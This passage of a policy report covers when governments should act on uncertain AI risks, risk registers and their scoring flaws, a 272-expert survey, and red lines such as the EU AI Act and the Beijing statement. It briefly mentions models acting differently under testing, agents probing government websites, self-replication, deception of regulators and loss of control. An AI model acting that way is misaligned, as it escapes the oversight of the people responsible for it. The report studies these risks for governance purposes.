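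Acting now costs 10 whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is imaginary, so its average cost is:

0.2 × [10q + 100(1 − q)] = 20 − 18q

Waiting is cheaper only if q is more than 10/18, or about 56%. The required q rises quickly as the danger becomes more probable:

| Probability that the danger is real | Waiting is cheaper if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 30% | 74% |
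| 50% | 89% |

People who agree about the danger may therefore still disagree about whether to wait, because they assign different values to q. Someone who thinks a government could shut down a dangerous system within days will set q high, while someone who expects copies of it to be all over the internet by then will set it low.

The answer also depends on whether the government can undo the measure. If it can repeal the measure and recover 6 of the 10 when the danger turns out not to be real, acting now costs 5.2 on average, and waiting is cheaper only if q is above 82%. If the measure becomes entrenched and costs another 5 when the danger is not real, the average cost of acting now rises to 14, and waiting is cheaper once q passes 33%. A law that expires unless lawmakers renew it is therefore easier to justify on weak evidence than one that is hard to repeal.

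The government can also spend money to raise q. Suppose q is 40%, so that waiting costs 12.8. If the government spends 1 on trained staff, emergency powers and a tested way of shutting systems down, and this raises q to 80%, preparing and then waiting costs 6.6 in total. That is less than the cost of acting now and about half the cost of waiting unprepared. How much preparation a safeguard needs depends on how long it takes to start working after a warning.

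The example favors waiting in one respect, because it assumes that a year will settle the question. The laboratory trial took eight weeks of work by 153 people and half a year of analysis, and it didn't settle its question. If a year passes and nobody learns anything, the government faces the same decision with less chance that action will work.

#### Ozone, and a limit to the argument

Treich thinks governments waited too long to protect the ozone layer. They knew by 1974 that chlorine high in the atmosphere could destroy ozone, but they did not sign the Montreal Protocol, which restricts the chemicals responsible, until 1987. He concedes that in 1974 a catastrophe looked improbable and that cutting emissions would surely have cost more than the expected benefit. But that calculation left out how long the damage would last and how much the world could still learn.

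*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that advancing science does not always mean governments should take precautions early. The paper considers a product that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that grows with the total amount people have consumed. If better science is coming, society can "learn then act" by consuming now and cutting back later if the product proves toxic, or "act then learn" by cutting back now to reduce the harm in case it is.

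In their model, the prospect of better science justifies cutting back earlier only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence has a technical meaning here: the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. If v is the value people place on what they consume, the condition is:

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

In the version of the model that economists use most often, this holds only if relative risk aversion is below one, and many economists assume it is higher. Gollier and Treich therefore say in *Option Value and Precaution* that the prescription of early precaution has "a weak economic basis". The result concerns a product whose harm builds up with use, so it fits the slow effects of chatbots on schools better than a single catastrophic release. Even so, anyone who argues for early action has to show more than that science is advancing and the harm may be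 permanent.

### Adopting a risky technology slowly

Governments can allow a technology in some industries before others, rather than allowing it everywhere or banning it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some industries will be unable to go back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster is slight evidence that the technology is safe, so society should start with the industries where the potential damage is smallest and extend the technology to others as it becomes more confident.

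They illustrate this for AI by assuming a 20% probability that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. They also assume that half of the industries using AI could not switch back, and that the damage in an industry would be one to five times its output. On these assumptions, the probability that a disaster is coming falls only to about 8% after 20 years without one and to about 3% after 40. If AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, society should take about 40 years to adopt it fully.

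If AI adds 1.8 points, its spread should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume more capable AI does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when the long-run gains are so large. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be small compared with output.

Left to themselves, companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with taxes that vary by industry. If that is too difficult, a government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough.

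In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the truth about AI's harms emerges with time, however little anyone uses AI. If people discover harms only by using it, slow adoption also slows learning.

A small example, similar to his model, shows the effect. A technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% probability that it also does damage of 4 in each period. Its average value over one period is 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, so nobody should adopt it for one period alone. But suppose that using it everywhere reveals whether it is safe. Society would lose 0.2 on average in the first period and then keep the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 0.7 on average in the second, for a total of 0.5. If society cannot abandon the technology, it loses 0.2 on average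 in each period and should not adopt it.

Gans is most convincing about harms that people can notice and reverse, such as bad advice from a customer-service chatbot, and least convincing about a model that might help somebody start a pandemic, because society would learn of the danger from the disaster itself. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn from early use and suggest trying a technology in a few industries first.

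The figures of 40 or 60 years should not be read as a schedule, because they depend on assumptions that nobody can check. By the time of the International AI Safety Report, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, so governments can no longer introduce AI slowly for general use. They can still decide, for example, how soon to let it run a power grid.

### How much evidence a law needs

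California had this argument over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that a rule based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He wanted a law based on evidence about how AI was developing.

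Newsom had a point about cost. Three months after the veto, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model, which rivaled leading American ones, had cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, but it suggests that a fixed threshold can quickly become outdated. Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year after the veto. The delay did not end in disaster, but a bad decision can still turn out well, so this doesn't prove that waiting was right.

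#### For and against evidence-based policy

Newsom sought advice from a group that included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who later wrote *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) with Rishi Bommasani and others in the journal *Science*. They want policy both to follow scientific evidence and to produce more of it. Governments can encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, protect outside researchers who probe models, and monitor harm once models are in use. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the field's main research conferences, find out what scientists agree on.

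A demand for evidence can become an excuse for delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that the tobacco industry used this rhetoric around 1965 and the fossil-fuel industry around 1985. If lawmakers set the standard of proof too high, they will neglect the risks that are hardest to study. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study risks. They list 15 ways to do so and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States could do much more.

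The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing good evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will escape human control. The tobacco history does show that companies have a motive to ask for more proof, which is a good reason not to let them control the research.

The two sides barely differ on gathering evidence. Laws that require disclosure or protect researchers impose little burden, are easy to repeal, and are useful whether or not the danger is real. The disagreement is over what companies should be allowed to do while the evidence is gathered.

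In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed that governments write strict requirements in advance, which would take effect automatically if AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. This would raise q, because lawmakers would do the slow work before they knew whether they would need it. The plan depends on somebody noticing when a model reaches the specified capability, which is harder if models behave differently during testing.

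#### Resilience and bottom lines

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to notice and fix most problems. They think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to justify drastic measures, and they warn that restricting advanced AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example through better defences against cyberattacks.

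Resilience is especially useful when experts disagree, because stronger computer security is worth having whether the attacker is an AI, a criminal gang or a foreign state. Bengio and colleagues also value it because other safeguards will sometimes fail. But resilience cannot help after a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to repair the damage. It also takes years to build, so people who favor it over early regulation still have to start early. Zhejiang's evacuation before Typhoon Bavi, for example, followed long preparation.

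The Chinese scholar Liu Yidong claims that bottom-line thinking can break the deadlock when experts disagree. Experts who cannot agree on how likely a catastrophe is may still agree that it must not happen, and officials can start planning from that agreement.

This works well for precautions with few drawbacks, such as a shutdown procedure, but less well for a ban on a whole class of models, because experts who think the danger is remote may consider the ban the greater risk. Officials can use an agreed bottom line to decide what to prepare for, but they still need some view of q to decide when to act.

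### The dispute over pace in 2026

By autumn 2026 the heads of AI companies were arguing publicly about timing. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems had begun to improve AI systems and that this was "starting to happen across the industry". If he is right, q is falling, because each month of delay leaves regulators further behind.

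Amodei proposed three steps, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, then coordinate the pace of development across the industry, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Neither man promised that his company would slow down alone. The outside evaluators will produce evidence, which Bommasani and Casper also want, but a slowdown depends on rivals and governments.

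Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company can hold back a model if it finds the dangers in time, but his argument does not cover a company that misses them, or one that finds them and releases the model anyway because a competitor is about to release its own.

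All three men have a commercial interest in the answer. A coordinated slowdown could protect the companies in front, while Meta has more to gain from catching up. These interests are a reason to look for evidence that none of them controls, but they don't make any of them wrong.

OpenAI soon had to stop some work whatever its rivals did. AP reported that by 25 September it had paused training of its latest models after its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had probed US government websites. OpenAI acted late, but it could at least stop its own training runs. It could not have stopped people from using copies of a model they had already downloaded.

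President Donald Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" on AI, and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" it, according to AP. On the same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by going faster.

The US government has nevertheless made some preparations. On 25 September it announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). A working channel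 and a competent force could make late action more likely to succeed, provided they have the staff and powers to act before an emergency begins.

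## Building a risk register

A government that expects to act late still has to decide which risks to prepare for. Organisations usually record these in a risk register, often a spreadsheet with one row for each risk. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September for departments that buy or build AI, includes a workbook and a procedure for filling it in, most of which a company could also follow.

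### Filling in the columns

The team first sets the register's scope by deciding which systems it covers, over what period, and whose losses count. Mistakes here are hard to notice later. A developer that registers only the risks of its released products will leave out anything a model might do during training or testing, and one that counts only its own losses will leave out most of the damage from a serious accident.

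Next the team lists hazards. The UK government wants engineers, lawyers, security staff and future users to do this together and to include scenarios "however unlikely they may seem". Its nine categories of questions, from financial loss to the safety of infrastructure, suit a department installing a chatbot better than a company training a frontier model. Such a company could start from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts most of the 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). Each entry should be an event that someone can try to prevent, such as "the agent deletes patient records and the backup fails", rather than a topic such as "loss of control".

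For each hazard, the team then writes a reasonable worst case, the most severe version that is still plausible enough to plan for. British planners leave out highly unlikely extremes to keep preparations proportionate. This approach is milder than the "extreme-case thinking" Xi asked for in April 2026. It is risky for AI because the extremes may account for most of the expected harm. A team can record the extreme it left out and its reasons, so that a reviewer can object. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the British method, advised looking at a range of scenarios.

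The register should give likelihood and harm as numerical ranges for a stated period, because verbal labels are unreliable. The UK government describes a 5–25% chance of a pandemic as "High", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* calls the same range for a cyberattack "highly unlikely". New AI systems have few past incidents to count, so the team has to combine test results, small trials and expert judgment, and note which of these each estimate rests on.

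Every row also needs an owner. Assigned responsibility was one of the four mechanisms in Xi's 2019 speech, and one question in the British toolkit is whether the people responsible have enough authority, staff and budget. One named person is better than a committee. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which many people share a responsibility and nobody takes it. A department that uses another company's model can disconnect it but can't retrain it, so the row should state which part of the risk its owner can control.

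Controls and gaps belong in separate columns so that a filter planned for next year isn't mistaken for current protection. The toolkit lists four ways to treat a risk: avoid it, limit it, transfer it or accept it. Transfer is limited because insurance can pay for an accident without reversing the harm.

The last column is the review date. A supplier can replace an AI model overnight, so the team should also review the row whenever the model, its users or its permissions change.

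### A complete row

The following row is invented. It concerns a water utility that lets an AI agent schedule its pumps.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Pumping for a city of 500,000 over the next 12 months, including residents' losses |
| Hazard | The supplier updates the model, and the agent shuts down the pumps |
| Reasonable worst case | Staff cannot restart the pumps for three days, and most of the city has no drinking water |
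| Likelihood | 0.5% to 3% |
| Harm | $20 million to $200 million, and up to 10 deaths |
| Evidence | Two brief faults last year, the supplier's tests and separate estimates by four engineers |
| Owner | The head of operations, by name, who may disconnect the agent without asking anyone |
| Working controls | Manual switches at every pumping station; the agent has no access to water treatment |
| Gap | Nobody on the night shift has ever run the pumps by hand |
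| Action and money | Monthly night drills, at $400,000 a year from the operations budget |
| Review | 1 December 2026, or before the supplier's next update if that is sooner |

The utility can decide about the drills despite the wide ranges. If the drills would avert 80% of the loss, the break-even probability is 2.5% for a $20 million loss and 0.25% for a $200 million loss. For a $100 million loss it is 0.5%, the bottom of the engineers' range. The utility can therefore study whether three days without water would cost the city more than $100 million, which is much easier than settling the argument about likelihood. Counting the deaths would strengthen the case for the drills.

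### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government published its latest register, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of a classified assessment and contains 95 risks, eight of which are linked scenarios. According to the government's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, a department or other public body owns and assesses each risk. Panels from industry, universities, charities and local bodies then challenge the assessments.

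The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials score each risk's likelihood from 1 to 5 and its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They score impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and the most severe consequences drive the result. A future pandemic gets a 4 for likelihood and a 5 for impact, on the assumption that up to half the population falls ill. A cyberattack on data centres also gets a 4 for likelihood but only a "moderate" impact, which Infosecurity Magazine reports as up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

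Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious attacks over two, because attackers change their methods quickly. An attack with a 10% chance over two years has about a 23% chance over five if the danger stays constant, so it appears on the grid as less likely than a storm with the same five-year chance.

The government treats AI, like climate change, as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Departments must show how AI affects each acute risk they own, such as a cyberattack that AI makes faster and easier. This approach works where AI worsens an existing danger, because the danger already has an owner and a plan.

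The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, includes an entry on AI. The government did not use its usual probabilities in the analysis, arguing that they work less well for lasting problems that affect whole systems. The AI entry covers biased decisions, job losses, fraud and the possible use of frontier models to design bioweapons. It lists examples of work under way, such as the AI Security Institute's tests of advanced models, but does not score the risk or name an owner for it.

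The chronic label fits gradual job losses better than a sudden loss of control, which would be an emergency. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next national register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister did not promise that it would, but said the technology department keeps a separate AI risk register that does (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He gave no estimates and named no risk owners, so his answer shows that officials have considered the danger but not how well they have prepared for it.

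### The American and Chinese frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The parts of a risk register fall under the framework's four functions: owners under govern, scope and hazards under map, estimates under measure, and controls and reviews under manage. As Saeri and colleagues note, NIST expects organisations to decide which risks to treat first because their resources are limited. But it lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, so two companies could both follow the framework and make opposite decisions about the same model.

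China's standards committee TC260 released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. The framework pairs risks with countermeasures, and Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) describes a mechanism for keeping the countermeasures up to date. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, summarises the changes from the 2024 edition in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The 2024 edition divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. The new edition adds "derivative" risks, wider effects such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern in the new edition about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

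TC260 grades risks in five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. None of these criteria is a probability, so the grades can be used for dangers whose likelihood nobody can estimate. However, a well-protected system and a poorly protected one could get the same grade. TC260 also reorganised its guidelines by the stages of a system's life, whereas the 2024 edition was organised by the groups of people involved with AI. An engineer can now see more easily what to do at each stage, but a company still has to decide who will do it.

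### Why scores mislead

Many registers combine likelihood and impact into a single number. In the British AI toolkit, teams score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. A 90% chance of losing $1 million can then score 5 (5 × 1), the same as a 1% chance of losing $10 billion (1 × 5). A manager who goes by the score will treat these risks as equal, even though the expected loss is $0.9 million for the first and $100 million for the second.

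Multiplying the scores goes wrong because they are only labels for bands, and the bands are not evenly spaced. The same government even uses two different sets:

| Likelihood score | National Risk Register | AI toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 5–20% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 20–50% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 50–80% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 80% |

A 30% chance scores 5 in the national register and 3 in the toolkit. The toolkit's bands suit ordinary project risks, such as delays and complaints, but work poorly for catastrophes, because a 4% chance of disaster and a one-in-a-million chance both score 1. The city's pumps have a 0.5% to 3% chance of failing, so their failure could never score more than 5 out of 25, however many people it harmed.

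Multiplying likelihood and impact scores can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose an impact score of 2 covers losses from $1 million to $10 million. A 51% chance of losing $1.1 million has a likelihood score of 4, for a total of 8, and a 49% chance of losing $9 million has a likelihood score of 3, for a total of 6. The risk with the lower total has an expected loss about eight times as large.

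Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI risks often follow this pattern, since chatbots make small mistakes every day and a catastrophe would be rare.

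Cox would still let people use a grid with caution if they explain the judgments behind it. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and would replace grids altogether with fully quantitative methods. For AI, the quantities are often guesses, but a team that scores a risk from 1 to 5 is guessing too, and the score doesn't show how unsure the team was. A range of 0.5% to 3% at least shows the uncertainty, and somebody with better evidence can correct it. A grid is fine as a picture for a meeting if the ranges stay in the register.

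Managers should compare how much harm each measure would avert with what it costs, because even good estimates of expected loss aren't enough to decide where to spend money. Spending $50,000 to halve a $1 million expected loss is worthwhile today, while a $10 million expected loss that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve research.

### The survey of 272 experts

For catastrophic AI risks, registers depend mostly on expert judgment. The largest recent attempt to collect such judgments on individual AI risks is the MIT-led study by Saeri and colleagues. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three.

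Each expert rated only those of the repository's 24 categories that they knew about. According to MIT FutureTech's dashboard, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

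The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 categories more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%, and the concentration of power was at 18.0%. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the average estimates stayed above 10% for five categories: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

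These figures are alarming, but there are reasons to doubt them. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no track record of accurate forecasting. Some nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues took part, so worried people may be overrepresented. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each category. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of this and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

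The probabilities also depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion worldwide over five years counts, even if nobody dies. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some AI-related risks were already causing more damage than that each year. Forecasting tournaments that required about 800 million deaths produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but this is very loose, because a tenfold difference can change a decision. For the developer in the invented release decision, a 2% chance of danger favored staged release and a 20% chance favored withholding the model.

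The ranking is not very firm either. The top five categories all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point severity scale. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when the experts picked the three risks that worried them most.

A team can use the survey to check whether its register has left out a whole category. It should not copy the percentages into the register, because they describe harm from AI worldwide, while each row describes what one organisation's systems might do. It also can't add the percentages up, since one accident could fall under several categories. The survey doesn't cover which safeguards work, so the information for the controls and gaps columns has to come from elsewhere.

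### How registers fail

A risk register can have every column filled in and still not protect anyone. An outsider without AI expertise can check for four common failures.

The most common sign that a risk has no owner is a row in the register that names a department or a committee. A reviewer can test this by asking who could switch the system off tonight. The risk has no owner yet if several people would have to meet first.

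A risk register goes out of date unless it has review dates that people keep. Signs of this are review dates that have passed without a review, or estimates that have stayed the same through several changes of model. If an estimate is unchanged after a major model update, usually nobody has reviewed it.

Some organisations score risks but never fund the work needed to reduce them, so the same gaps appear in one review after another. Comparing the register with the budget takes an afternoon and probably reveals more than any other check.

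Teams also leave out unprecedented risks because they have no data on them, which can leave a register that lists only things that have already happened. Teams should enter these risks with a wide range of estimates and an action to narrow it, such as a test or a trial.

The AI entry in Britain's Chronic Risks Analysis has no owner and no estimate, so it would fail some of these checks. The government designed the analysis to help people think about the future, and plans a new edition before the end of this Parliament. It would be unfair to criticise the analysis for failing the checks, but it would be a mistake to use it as a working register.

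Even a register that passes every check doesn't limit which risks can be accepted. It ranks risks and assigns them to owners, who may accept them. An owner could enter a 2% chance of a million deaths, list the controls, set a review date, mark the row "accepted", and still follow the procedure correctly. If there are outcomes that no owner may accept, the organisation has to specify them outside the register.

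## Drawing red lines

People use the phrase "red line" for three different rules about AI:

- A use ban forbids people to do something with an AI system, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour.
- A behaviour ban forbids a system to do something even when its user asks for it, such as breaking into other people's computers.
- A capability threshold forbids a developer to let a model pass a certain level of ability until stated safeguards are in place.

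The computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues distinguish use bans from behaviour bans in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. A behaviour ban could forbid an AI agent from spying on people through their webcams, even if that would help it with a legitimate request. Governments mostly enforce use bans by punishing people afterwards, but for behaviour bans they can also set design requirements in advance, as they do for aircraft.

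Capability thresholds are less strict than red lines because a developer may pass one once it has the required safeguards. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, leading companies promised to name the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Each company decides in its own frontier safety policy what counts as adequate.

The same danger can fall under all three rules. A use ban makes it a crime to build a biological weapon with a model's help, but a terrorist is already breaking the law. A behaviour ban requires the model to refuse to help, but users keep finding ways to trick models. A capability threshold requires extra safeguards once tests show that the model could help, but the tests may miss that ability. The user is to blame for breaching a use ban, the designer for breaching a behaviour ban, and the executive who approved the release for breaching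 a capability threshold.

### Absolute rules and case-by-case decisions

A perfect judge who decides each case on its merits should never do worse than a fixed rule, because the judge could follow the rule whenever the rule gave the right answer. But real judges make mistakes, and a developer under commercial pressure will make more of them in its own favor.

Suppose a company receives 100 requests a year to let its model do something dangerous. Five deserve approval and would bring 10 units of benefit each. Reviewers approve all five, but they also wrongly approve 2% of the other 95, or about two a year. A total ban gives up 50 units of benefit, but it is still the better policy if the average wrong approval does more than about 26 units of harm. If pressure from customers raises the error rate to 10%, that threshold falls to about 5.

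If 50 of the 100 requests deserve approval, a ban gives up a benefit of 500 to prevent one mistake a year, so it is worthwhile only if that mistake would do more than 500 in harm. Absolute rules therefore suit acts that are rarely justified and very harmful when they go wrong. They don't suit security testing, where experts break into computers every day with the owners' permission. A rule can exempt authorised work, but then somebody has to decide who may authorise it.

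A fixed rule also makes it easier to refuse an offer. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War set limits on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance at home. The company refused to drop these limits in early 2026, according to the campaign page of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits. They could do so quickly because the limits could be stated in one sentence. But the contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size, so the case doesn't show whether Anthropic would keep the rule if offered much more money.

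Rivals also find simple limits easier to agree on. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "no gas" was a limit both sides in the Second World War could recognise without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions of how much and where. In 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems, so the agreement depends on both wanting to keep it.

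After a breach, investigators only have to establish what happened and who was responsible, not whether the benefits were worth the risk.

Absolute rules work worst when they forbid outcomes and preventing one forbidden outcome means causing another. In a worse storm than Typhoon Bavi, for example, Zhejiang's officials might have had to flood a city to save a dam, breaking one of their bottom lines to keep another. Bans on acts rarely cause this problem because a system can obey all of them by doing nothing. A developer should therefore make "the model must not copy itself without permission" an absolute rule and leave "nobody may ever lose control of an AI system" as a goal for planners.

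### Four tests of a workable line

A red line needs clear wording, a way to detect a breach, a named enforcer and a stated consequence. If any of these is missing, people can cross the line and continue.

Russell and his colleagues at the World Economic Forum propose tests for choosing what to forbid. The behaviour should be well defined, measurable and obviously unacceptable, and the ban should apply everywhere. They admit that several of their nine examples fall short. Whether a model has given effective advice on weapons depends on what the user intends and already knows, and countries define discrimination and defamation differently.

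Four well-known sets of red lines vary in how well they meet the tests: the prohibited practices in the EU's AI Act; the Beijing statement, which Chinese and Western scientists issued as IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024); the Global Call; and a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI.

| Red lines | Wording | Detection | Enforcer | Consequence |
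|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legal definitions, some of them vague | Complaints and inspections | National authorities | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Beijing statement | One or two sentences per line | Methods still to be developed | None; domestic regulators proposed | None; loss of market access proposed |
| Global Call | Examples only | None; an international inspection body proposed | None; national governments proposed | None; severe national penalties proposed |
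| Shanghai framework | A threshold for each type of risk | Tests of the model | The developer | Possible limits on development or release |

#### The EU's prohibited practices

The first bans under the EU's AI Act have applied since February 2025. They include bans on subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, some sorting of people by biometric data and police use of live facial recognition in public places. From 2 December 2026 the EU also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law that added these bans also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require companies to assess and manage risks, to December 2027 and August 2028. In this case at least, the prohibitions proved more durable than the risk-management rules.

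The new bans are the easiest to enforce, because a victim can show the image and an investigator can try the product. The ban on manipulation is harder to enforce, because it applies only if the manipulation distorts people's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and the victims may never notice. The ban on live facial recognition isn't a true red line, since the police are allowed to use the technology to find missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or locate suspects in serious crimes.

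None of these bans deals with loss of control. They apply to the sale and use of AI systems, so they don't cover what a model does inside the developer's laboratory, and the Act exempts military systems. The Act handles catastrophic risks from general-purpose models through separate duties on their developers.

#### The Beijing statement and the Shanghai framework

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced the Beijing statement in March 2024. Its five red lines concern self-replication and self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deception. The last rules out any system that could consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four. This matters because they would have no way to check whether such a system had crossed those lines.

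The signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems would stay within the lines, governments to register large models and training runs, and scientists to develop tests before there was a serious risk of a breach. Under their plan, which they had no power to carry out, an international audit would check each country's rules, and access to global markets would depend on the result.

The Shanghai framework, published in July 2025, is closer to something a company could use. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes its two levels. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one adds protection and oversight before continuing. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release. The framework sets detailed thresholds for cyberattacks,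 biological threats and loss of control.

One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework pairs it with two sets of test questions on biology. These questions are easy to run and repeat, but unlike the trial with 153 novices, they don't measure practical help in the laboratory. The wording is also a problem, because even a search engine lowers barriers a little. The framework is voluntary, and each developer judges for itself whether it has crossed a red line.

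### The Global Call and its deadline

The Global Call began on 22 September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's new session. Its supporters asked governments to agree on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. By July 2026, more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The campaign offers examples ranging from nuclear launch decisions to AI systems that nobody can switch off. It doesn't endorse any particular lines, which made the call easy to sign but left the difficult negotiations for later.

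The organisers planned for governments to endorse a first set of lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026, and for a UN meeting in Geneva to define them more precisely in July. By the end of the year, the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries would start negotiating a treaty. The campaign's account of its progress lists six workshops in five countries but no endorsement from the governments in Delhi. Although definitions are much harder to agree on than subjects, the same six subjects came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children.

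By late November 2026, governments had not reached the agreement, and nothing suggested they would in the five weeks left. They had instead produced several weaker texts.

On 21 September, 22 political leaders called for a possible UN institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. They did not specify the thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

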